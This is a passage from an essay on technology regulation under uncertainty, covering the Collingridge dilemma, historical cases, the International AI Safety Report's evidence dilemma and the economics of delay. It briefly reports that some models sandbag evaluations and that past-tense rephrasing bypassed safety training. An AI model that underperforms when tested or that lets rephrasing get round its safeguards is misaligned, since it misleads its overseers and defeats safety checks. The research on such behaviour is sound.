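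The criticism most weakens the dilemma's unstated premise that every attempt at control comes either early or late. Liebert and Schmidt point out that research continues throughout innovation, so no single date marks the early stage. When a carmaker chooses a new type of battery, for example, the battery is at an early stage of its development even though the car is at a very late one. Regulators may therefore get several chances to influence a technology, although each new component also introduces new unknowns.

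Another difficulty concerns the values by which people judge a technology. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google sold to early testers from 2013. People in these discussions expressed new meanings of privacy. This makes sense because someone wearing Glass can record people without the warning that raising a camera gives. Kudina and Verbeek propose studying such "morality in the making" as a modest form of anticipation, based on what people are already saying.

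The evidence from online comments is limited. Commenters are not a cross-section of the public, few had worn Google Glass, and Google ended consumer sales in early 2015, before most people could get used to it. But if technology does change people's values in this way, early regulators lack some of the standards by which people will later judge their decisions. People may later stop objecting to a loss of privacy because the technology has made it normal, so an absence of complaints would be poor evidence that nothing was lost.

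### Four histories

The arguments so far do not establish how often a technology is both poorly understood early on and expensive to control later. The table's dates for when evidence became sufficient are judgements, and a stricter standard of proof would make them later.

| Case | First warning | Sufficient evidence | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1979 at the latest, for harm to children | 1986 in the United States; 2021 worldwide |
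| CFCs | 1974 | 1985 to 1988 | Treaty in 1987; phase-out in rich countries by 1996 |
| Thalidomide | 1960 for nerve damage; 1961 for birth defects | November 1961 | November 1961 in West Germany |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None of the feared danger | Voluntary pause in 1974; US guidelines in 1976 |

#### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned of the danger to the public in 1922, and sales began the next year. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, but in January 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for more research, and the industry paid for and controlled most of it. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading expert, became the main scientific authority on environmental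 lead, and the threshold for safe exposure based on his findings proved wrong.

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the industry's account of normal lead levels in 1965. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. By then the United States had begun to reduce lead in petrol, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet other pollution rules. A rule that took full effect in 1986 cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

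Early ignorance explains little of this delay. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also reduced knocking. Officials lacked proof of harm at the low doses the public breathed, and they let sales continue until someone supplied it. Parson draws on Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993) to describe a similar pattern in fisheries. When the sustainable catch is uncertain, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and people overfish despite laws meant to stop them. Controlling leaded petrol was very slow but fairly cheap in the end, because refiners could make another fuel and drivers could keep driving.

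#### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, fit Collingridge's early phase much better. Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive, helped develop them in 1928 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. They made homes safer, but nobody knew how they could damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the chemistry in 1974, after more than forty years of use.

The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had fully settled the cause of the hole. The treaty at first required a cut of only about half, and later amendments required a phase-out. Control was affordable because a few companies made most CFCs, and several of them could sell the substitutes.

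Parson nevertheless puts CFCs among the hard cases. When scientists discover a new way in which a familiar product does harm, honest doubt is unavoidable at first, and firms with something to lose raise further doubts. But the damage resulted from the chemistry of CFCs and depended little on how people used their refrigerators, which made the remedy easier to specify. The ozone layer has recovered much more slowly than the industry adapted. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until the 2060s.

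#### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Doctors had linked it to nerve damage by 1960. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal that the drug was causing severe malformations in babies, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. Withdrawal was easy because other sedatives were available and nothing else depended on this one. Yet the drug harmed more than 10,000 children, including some born after the withdrawal whose mothers had already taken it.

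Almost all the harm occurred before anyone recognised the mistake. Babies were born months after their mothers took the drug, and each doctor saw only a few cases.

The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide. From September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to clear the drug because the company's safety data were inadequate. She didn't need to foresee the birth defects, because the law let her withhold approval until the company supplied better evidence. If the drug had been safe, her refusals would have looked like needless delay.

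#### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as researchers became more confident that the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

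In this case, people controlled a technology early, when they knew very little about it, and loosened the controls as they learned more. Parson attributes this to the feared harm coming from research itself. Public agencies paid for much of the work and could attach conditions, and the researchers belonged to a small community that could argue in detail without much inflammatory rhetoric. These circumstances did not last, and when Parson wrote, hobbyists could buy a gene-editing kit for about $200.

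He is careful about calling Asilomar a success. The scientists may have assessed the risk well, or they may have known so little that the assessment was a ritual and they were lucky. The guidelines also dealt mainly with laboratory accidents and did not settle the later disputes over genetically modified crops, which are closer to the social consequences Collingridge had in mind.

### Late lessons and false alarms

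Four cases cannot show what usually happens. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a larger collection from the European Environment Agency, includes 14 case studies in a first volume published in 2001 and 20 more published in 2013. Its main finding is that governments often take decades to act on sound warnings. For example, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos harmed workers, but the United Kingdom did not complete its ban until 1999.

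The editors of the first volume chose hazards understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They also looked for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but the people who suggested candidates did not take up the invitation to write about them. The volume therefore consists almost entirely of warnings that turned out to be right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 early warnings are correct, and governments ignore 20 of those 50 for decades. A book about the 20 would make a strong case for acting on warnings, but a regulator facing all 1,000 would still not know which to believe.

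Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed part of this problem in the 2013 volume by examining 88 cases that various authors had described as false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and the swine flu that led the United States to begin mass vaccination in 1976. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the matter, and in some the government had never regulated the risk.

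This is good evidence against the claim that history is full of well-documented false alarms, because critics of regulation had a strong incentive to publicise their best examples. The share of all warnings that are false could still be higher than 4 or 5 per cent, because some of the unsettled cases may prove to be false alarms, and the 88 do not include forgotten warnings or products that developers abandoned for fear of a rule. The agency documents real delays, but a government cannot determine from them how many mistaken restrictions it should accept to avoid such delays.

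### A tendency that varies with the technology

This record contradicts the strict version of the dilemma, in which control always comes too early to be informed or too late to be practical. Scientists restrained recombinant DNA research while they knew little about it, and a company withdrew thalidomide within days of learning of the harm it caused. Parson draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. He treats knowledge and control as varying separately, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, aviation authorities cannot foresee every accident, but control is easier because they have few manufacturers to supervise, aircraft are standardised and the industry accepts strict rules.

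A weaker version of the dilemma survives, in which knowledge tends to improve as control gets harder, though how much depends on the technology. Parson expects the most trouble when a harm works through a newly discovered mechanism, when it depends on how people respond to a technology, or when a single name covers many different activities. Smartphones are an example of the second, since their effect on road safety depends on what drivers do with them. He lists artificial intelligence under the third, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A rule that covers everything under such a broad name can easily catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and small technical changes may be enough to escape it, as happened with clumsy laws against cloning. Parson found these patterns by looking back at cases whose outcomes he knew, so they are better for identifying where trouble is likely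 than for predicting it.

General-purpose AI also fits the second difficulty, because its harms depend heavily on its users. Controlling a model that a company runs itself is closer to the thalidomide case, while controlling a model once its weights are public is closer to the CFC case.

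## The evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report

The evidence dilemma is about harms that could be recognised too late even if their source is easy to withdraw, as happened when doctors were slow to recognise the harms of thalidomide.

### How the wording changed

The term "evidence dilemma" does not appear in the executive summary of the interim version of May 2024, but the idea had forerunners. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that AI markets move so fast that a regulatory fix may be out of date by the time a government adopts it. He also wrote that policymakers must judge how much caution to show towards risks that remain ambiguous. He treated fast technology and weak evidence as separate problems.

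The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, describes the dilemma in one of its key findings. According to the report, policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an imminent advance without much scientific evidence. Measures taken in advance "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If policymakers wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make mitigation impossible.

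The timing of the edition's publication illustrated the problem. The cutoff for evidence was 5 December 2024. Before the edition appeared the next month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio admitted in an added note that he had until recently thought one of these results out of reach, and he pointed out that there was no public information about what o3 could do in practice. A government reading the edition when it came out therefore had strong evidence that capabilities had advanced, but almost none about the consequences.

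Two shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains that developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on how well they work. Neither the highlights of the first update nor the main text of the second mentions an evidence dilemma, but this lack of evidence about safeguards is similar. A regulator may therefore not know whether a danger is real or whether the proposed measure would prevent it.

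Bengio and colleagues brought the term back in the February 2026 edition and described the early mistake differently. The table compares the main wordings.

| Edition and place | If policymakers act early | If they wait |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, key findings | Measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation impossible |
| January 2025, executive summary | Measures may prove unnecessary | Society may be vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly |
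| February 2026, executive summary | Ineffective interventions may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to potentially serious harm |
| February 2026, introduction | Interventions may be ineffective or even harmful | Societies may be vulnerable to potential risks |

A government would need different kinds of evidence to avoid these early mistakes. Suppose the regulator in the pathogen case orders a filter on biological questions. The filter is unnecessary if the model gives novices no real help. It is ineffective if the help is real but users get round it by rephrasing their questions. It is harmful if it drives them to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. An uplift study could reveal the first mistake, but only evidence about the filter and its users could reveal the other two.

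The word "entrenching" implies that a bad measure may last. The executive summary does not explain how this would happen, but the chapter on risk management contains a plausible example. Some rules use a threshold of training compute to determine how strictly a developer must manage a model's risks. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. By then the threshold may be entrenched, like the technologies Collingridge described.

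The 2026 wordings in the table also drop the warning that mitigation could become impossible. They therefore make early action look somewhat worse, and waiting somewhat less dangerous, than the 2025 key findings did. This may only reflect drafting, since the wording also varies within each edition.

### The argument step by step

The two full editions together contain an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

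1. The capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly and sometimes unpredictably.
2. Evidence about the risks, and about measures against them, takes longer to collect.
3. Governments must therefore often decide before they have good evidence.
4. If they act at that point, the measure may be unnecessary, ineffective or harmful, and may be hard to remove.
5. If they wait, harm may arrive before society has protected itself, and mitigation may then be impossible.
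6. Therefore acting early and waiting can both be serious mistakes.

The third premise depends on AI models improving faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects. This would be less of a problem if developers stopped improving their models, because researchers would eventually learn what the existing ones do, or if researchers could measure the effects of each new model within a week.

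The fifth premise is most convincing if risks can appear suddenly. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for a good survey would have received the results after its pupils had changed their habits. But part of this increase came from wider access to AI, since OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months. The example is better evidence that a harm can spread quickly after a product's release than that capabilities advance suddenly. Schools could also respond after cheating had spread, for instance by holding more exams in person.

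Severe harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, are more likely to be impossible to mitigate. But Bengio and colleagues say the evidence for risks that may come with future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The case for early action is therefore strongest for the worst harms, even though the evidence for them is often the weakest. Governments cannot settle the matter by pointing to past cases, but this does not refute the argument, which is about deciding with weak evidence.

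The dilemma does not imply that the two mistakes are equally likely or equally bad, or that governments have only two options. Some wordings contrast early action with waiting for "conclusive" evidence, which leaves out the many decisions that governments make on partial evidence. Bengio mentions arrangements that may reduce the dilemma, including if-then commitments and requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

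### What causes the dilemma

In section 3.1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss ten challenges in four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They argue that scientific gaps and information asymmetries create the evidence dilemma, while market failures and institutional problems make it worse and persist even when evidence is available.

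#### Gaps in scientific understanding

The evaluation gap between pre-release tests and real use is the scientific gap that affects regulators most directly. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model may pass a multiple-choice test by using shortcuts that would not help it with a real problem. In experiments, some models have also performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, which researchers call "sandbagging".

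Even a sound test may miss harms that appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A regulator who relied on the scores would not have noticed the change. Testers also cannot anticipate every way people will phrase a request. Researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could bypass a model's safety training.

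The gap can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, fell by as much as 65 per cent when researchers rephrased the benchmark questions. A government that relied on the original scores might restrict a model for an ability it does not reliably have. Because tests can err in both directions, regulators cannot correct for the gap by assuming every model is more dangerous than its scores suggest.

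Older industries can often give stronger assurances of safety. Bengio notes in the interim version that nuclear operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Nobody can yet give a comparable assurance for a general-purpose model. Developers train these models by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers and often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output. The training objective may also capture only part of what they want, since a model that predicts the next word well is not necessarily accurate or helpful.

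#### Information asymmetries

Some of the evidence that governments lack already exists, but companies keep it to themselves. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they met during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues explain that filtering the training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, so a regulator who doesn't know whether the developer did this lacks a useful clue to what the model can do. Companies also have more capable systems in-house than the ones they offer the public. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's work by repeating it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

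Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting their intellectual property and keeping their models secure. Governments would not necessarily get companies' test results by waiting, since a company may have no more reason to publish them next year than it has now. A duty to disclose them could help much sooner, but a government cannot close scientific gaps this way, because nobody has the missing knowledge to disclose.

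Bengio and colleagues report some progress on the evidence dilemma. Several jurisdictions have introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, and independent researchers can now study more capable open-weight models. The rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

#### Market failures and institutional problems

Even with better evidence, a company may not have enough reason to act. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears much of the harm, so the developer may have too little financial reason to prevent it even if it knows exactly how often this happens. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability for many harms is also unclear, since responsibility may be divided among the developer of the model, the company that builds an application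 on it, the organisation that deploys the application and the user.

Institutions can also fail to act on good evidence. Suppose one country's government has convincing evidence that a type of model is dangerous. If no other country restricts it, the developer may move somewhere with looser rules and still reach users everywhere. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on common rules, but negotiations take time, and countries lose some freedom to adapt the rules to their own circumstances.

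The causes of the dilemma are hard to separate from the factors that make it worse. A company that rushes a release because of competition spends less time on tests, so a market failure can be one reason the evidence is missing. In the summary that opens the same section, Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to all these challenges together. The distinction is still useful because a government that only funds more research would leave the market and institutional problems largely unchanged.

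### How it differs from the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

Collingridge and the Safety Report agree that people know too little about a technology when it is new, but they disagree about what goes wrong later. In Collingridge's account, people eventually recognise the harm, but by then the technology is too embedded to change easily. In the Safety Report, the danger of waiting is that harm occurs before defences are ready, which can happen while the technology is still new and easy to withdraw.

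A government can therefore face one dilemma without the other. It faces the evidence dilemma with hardly any entrenchment if a company releases a model over the internet and someone uses it to make a pathogen within a week. Nobody depends on the model yet, so the company can switch it off in an afternoon, but this does not help the people already infected. A government faces the Collingridge dilemma if offices use a writing assistant for ten years while researchers slowly establish that it weakens critical thinking. By then the government has good evidence and no emergency, but employers have reorganised their work around the assistant.

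The accounts also differ on whether people eventually learn a technology's effects. Collingridge expected these to become apparent once the technology was widely used. With AI, developers may have replaced a model by the time researchers finish studying it, and the results may not apply to its successor. Evidence could therefore lag for as long as capabilities keep changing quickly, even though more research is done every year.

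Bengio and colleagues describe entrenchment in Collingridge's sense, although they list it as an institutional challenge rather than as part of the definition of the evidence dilemma. They point out that hospitals, banks and schools increasingly rely on a few models, so one fault can spread to all of them, and that repairing a model after deployment disrupts its users' work.

The pacing problem concerns the speed of law. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They consider this one of the challenges that worsen the evidence dilemma. The next table sets out the differences.

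| Problem | What falls behind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma of control | Knowledge of harm falls behind society's dependence on the technology | Technologies that stay easy to change |
| Evidence dilemma | Evidence falls behind capabilities and the harm they may cause | Faster evidence, or defences that are ready in advance |
| Pacing problem | Law falls behind technological change | Faster or more adaptable lawmaking |

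The delays in evidence and law can add up. Suppose a harm will appear in four years, researchers need two years to produce convincing evidence of it, and a parliament needs three years to pass and apply a law. Either delay alone would leave enough time. But if the parliament waits for the evidence, the law takes effect after five years, one year too late. The parliament could begin drafting before the evidence is complete, or it could pass a general law in advance and let an agency fill in the details. Either way, it would have to do some of the work while it still knew little. These figures are invented.

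### No policy recommendations

In keeping with the Safety Report's mandate, Bengio recommends no policies and leaves policymakers to balance AI's opportunities against its risks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues said they aimed to help policymakers deal with the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

This restraint probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support the same document. The report explains that acting early and waiting can both be mistakes, but it leaves open the hardest part of the decision, which is judging which mistake is worse and how much evidence is enough.

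The report's focus on risks also affects how serious the two mistakes look. The 2025 edition deliberately leaves out a full assessment of AI's benefits, and the 2026 edition also concentrates on risks. Yet lost benefits are a large part of the harm done by an unnecessary restriction. In the pathogen case, a government could read a careful account of what might happen if the model helped a terrorist, but would have to look elsewhere for an estimate of how much a ban would harm medical research. Bengio acknowledges that good policymaking requires considering both risks and benefits.

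### Dobbe's criticism

Dobbe (2025), a system-safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, responded to the first full edition about a week after it appeared. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that the edition treats safety mainly as a technical problem with technical solutions. System safety has dealt with software-controlled systems for decades, and its engineers look for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules. They regard safety as a property of that arrangement, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

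Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and the model makes a serious mistake in one summary out of a thousand. Doctors who have time to check each summary against the record may catch nearly all the mistakes. But if managers have cut the time for each patient because the model is fast, patients may die at the same error rate. A better benchmark would not distinguish between these two situations. For this reason, Dobbe insists that reliability, meaning how consistently a model does its task, is not the same as safety. He goes further and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

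Dobbe doesn't reject the evidence dilemma, and he counts the lack of evidence for policymaking among the non-technical factors that the 2025 edition rightly covers. But if he is right about safety, a government that waits for better tests of models may be waiting for the wrong evidence, and would learn more from watching how hospitals, banks and schools use the models. The second Key Update gives him some support. It cites research showing that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

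Dobbe's criticism is less fair where he suggests that the report overlooked these matters. The interim version already states that political, legal and social measures are as important as technical ones, although it does not discuss them. Dobbe concedes that the 2025 edition mentions system safety and non-technical factors such as competition, but objects that its executive summary omits the need for system safety.

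The 2026 edition addresses part of the criticism, intentionally or not. The chapter called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 is now "Risk management", and it covers how organisations assign responsibility and how society can absorb harm. Bengio and colleagues list system safety analysis among the methods for assessing risk and name Dobbe among their informal reviewers. They also recognise that understanding risk requires studying real deployments, including how different users interact with a system. This kind of evidence usually becomes available only after release, so a government that accepts Dobbe's point will find it harder to gather all the evidence it needs beforehand.

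## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

While researchers collect evidence about a technology, people either remain exposed to its possible harm or go without its benefits. Economists have studied how to weigh these downsides since the 1970s, mostly for forests, pollution and the climate, and more recently for AI. Their work describes when waiting is the better choice, a question that the Safety Report leaves to governments.

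### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Two articles introduced the idea to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody knows how much people will later value it. The owner of an untouched valley can still develop it next year, but cannot turn it back into wilderness afterward. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

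In an invented example, a road would be worth 60, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 20 or 90, with equal chances, for an average of 55. A planner who compares averages builds the road. A planner who first finds out what the forest is worth builds the road if the answer is 20 and keeps the forest if it is 90, for an average of 75. Waiting is therefore worth up to 15 more than building at once. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, because the gain comes entirely from being able to use the information. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

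Delay also has a cost, since drivers go without the road in the meantime. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that businesses should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By the same rule, the planner should accept a year's delay if it costs less than 15 and the year will reveal what the forest is worth.

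The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed more formally that option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the whole decision, although some of its conclusions need changing when the planner can develop part of the land. A government gets no benefit from postponing a rule if it doesn't pay for research or would make the same decision whatever the research found.

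### Irreversible harm and sunk costs

The forest stays as it is while the planner waits, but people go on using a technology while a government waits to regulate it. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) identifies two kinds of irreversibility in such decisions that "work in opposite directions". Irreversible damage favours acting early, while a policy's sunk costs, which nobody can recover, favour waiting. For example, a power company that fits equipment to clean its smoke does not get its money back if acid rain turns out to do little harm.

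In AI policy, both acting early and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a reason to act beforehand. But if a government forbids publication and the model proves harmless, researchers cannot recover the years they worked without it, and firms cannot recover what they spent on compliance.

Economists have not found a general answer to which effect is stronger. Pindyck reports a result by Charles Kolstad for a pollutant that never disappears. If the policy has no sunk cost, the faster society expects to learn, the less it should pollute at first. If part of the policy's cost is sunk, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution at first.

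In Pindyck's own models, greater uncertainty always leads to more delay, even when the damage is completely irreversible. One numerical example has a permanent pollutant whose stock may fluctuate at random. Without fluctuations, the government should act at once. With some fluctuation, it should wait until the stock exceeds 6.74 million tons, and with fluctuations four times as large, until it exceeds 16.21 million tons. Uncertainty favors delay because adopting the policy commits society to the cost of all future reductions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck concedes that assuming all of a policy's costs are sunk may be extreme.

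His reasoning suits harms that build up gradually, such as pupils' growing reliance on chatbots. It suits the release of a dangerous model's weights much less well, because all the irreversible harm may become possible during a single week's delay. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the economic irreversibility, which includes political inflexibility as well as sunk costs, is often the stronger of the two. He re-examines that result for cases where damage becomes irreversible at a tipping point that people can still avoid.

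### A worked example

In this invented example, a government believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a type of AI model poses a severe risk (*p* = 0.2). If the risk is real and the government does nothing, the loss is 100 units (*L*), where a unit could be a billion pounds. A rule costs 10 units (*c*) and averts the whole loss if the government adopts it now.

The government can also wait for evidence that will settle whether the risk is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. By then some of the harm will have happened, so the late rule averts only a share *m* of the loss. The expected costs are:

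*acting now = c = 10*

*waiting = p[c + (1 − m)L]*

Doing nothing would cost 20 on average, so a government that considers only adopting the rule now or never adopting it will adopt it now. The option to wait may change that decision. The table gives the cost of waiting for two values of *m*, followed by some other strategies.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
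| Wait; the late rule averts 90% of the loss | 0.2 × (10 + 10) | 4 |
| Wait; the late rule averts 30% | 0.2 × (10 + 70) | 16 |
| Pay 1 for earlier evidence; the rule then averts 80% | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) | 7 |
| The same, but the tests miss a real risk 30% of the time | 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100) | 11.2 |
| Act now with a rule that recovers 75% of its cost if the risk is absent | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 | 4 |

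#### How much a late rule can still avert

The choice between acting now and simply waiting depends on *m*. Waiting saves the government an expected 8, because there is an 80 per cent chance that it will never need to pay the 10, but it also brings an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *m*) from acting late. The two amounts are equal when *m* is 0.6.

The value of *m* is high when a harm develops slowly or people can repair it, as might be true of a writing assistant's effect on critical thinking, and low when a harm arrives quickly or nobody can undo it, as with the release of a pathogen.

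The value of *m* at which the two options cost the same also depends on the other figures:

*m\* = 1 − (1 − p)c / (pL)*

If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, *m\** rises from 0.6 to 0.96, so a government should wait only if a late rule would still avert nearly all of the loss. If the loss stays at 100 but the rule costs 20 instead of 10, *m\** falls to 0.2, and waiting becomes attractive even when a late rule would avert little of the loss.

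These results assume that the early rule works perfectly. If it averts only half the loss, acting now costs 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 20, which is no better than doing nothing. In this example, an ineffective early rule costs more than an unnecessary one, and waiting would be cheaper than adopting the ineffective rule even with *m* at 0.3, provided that the evidence helps the government design a rule that works as well as the example assumes.

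#### Paying for earlier evidence

When a late rule would avert only 30 per cent of the loss, the government can reduce its expected cost from 16 to 7 by paying 1 for earlier evidence. This assumes that the evidence arrives early enough to raise *m*, the share of the loss a late rule averts, to 0.8. The price of the evidence matters much less than its timing, since the government could pay up to 4 before adopting the rule at once became the better option.

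The result depends more on the assumption that the tests are accurate. If they miss a real risk 30 per cent of the time and the full loss follows, the expected cost rises to 11.2, which is more than the cost of acting now. The tests are worth running only if they miss fewer than about 21 per cent of real risks. A false alarm does less damage than a miss, because it leads the government to make an unnecessary rule at a cost of 10, while a miss raises the cost from 30 to 100. If the tests instead raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of the cases where the risk was absent, the expected cost would be 9.4.

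The figure of 11.2 is also based on the assumption that officials stop looking after a clean test result. If they kept looking, and later evidence still allowed them to avert 30 per cent of the loss, the cost would be 10, the same as for acting now. Given the evaluation gap, an AI regulator should probably treat the 30 per cent miss rate as a serious possibility and budget for monitoring after a reassuring test.

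#### Recovering the cost of an early rule

If 75 per cent of an early rule's cost can be recovered when the risk proves absent, the rule has an expected cost of 4, the same as waiting in the most favourable case. The rule's expected cost does not depend on *m*, because the rule is in place before any harm occurs.

It depends instead on the refund. To get one, someone has to establish that the risk is absent, which is often harder than establishing that it is real, and the government then has to remove a rule that may have become entrenched. Most of the cost must also stop when the rule is lifted, as the cost of running a filter would. If the government never lifts the rule, or if firms spent the whole 10 at the start, the expected cost goes back to 10. If lifting the rule recovers half of the 10, the expected cost is 6.

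### Evidence that comes with time and evidence that comes with use

In the example, the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the model. Some evidence does come with time alone, because researchers can test a model in a laboratory, run an uplift study with volunteers, or study how a similar technology behaved elsewhere. Other evidence, such as the effects of mass commuting by car, exists only once many people use the technology. Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite advice about the pace of adoption, largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether the evidence depends on widespread use.

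#### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector, such as banking or education, can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, since a more capable system is more dangerous when people misuse it.

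Society learns about the risk as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. The speed of this learning does not depend on how many sectors have switched. The authors defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched cannot return to the old technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The probability that a disaster still lies ahead then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and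 to 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. This is because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start loses a smaller part of the total. If the damage would be less than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

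The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the model and are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman call the uncertainty about the real values huge. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people discover misuses or learn to use the technology safely, but they leave this possibility to future work.

#### Gans: learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models AI adoption over two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

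Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm without any adoption. He considers this suitable for drugs and many physical products, but less so for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI, for example, may discourage students from working by making them harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also give them personal tuition. A short trial could detect the discouragement but miss the benefit. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the effects he thinks people can hardly assess without real deployment.

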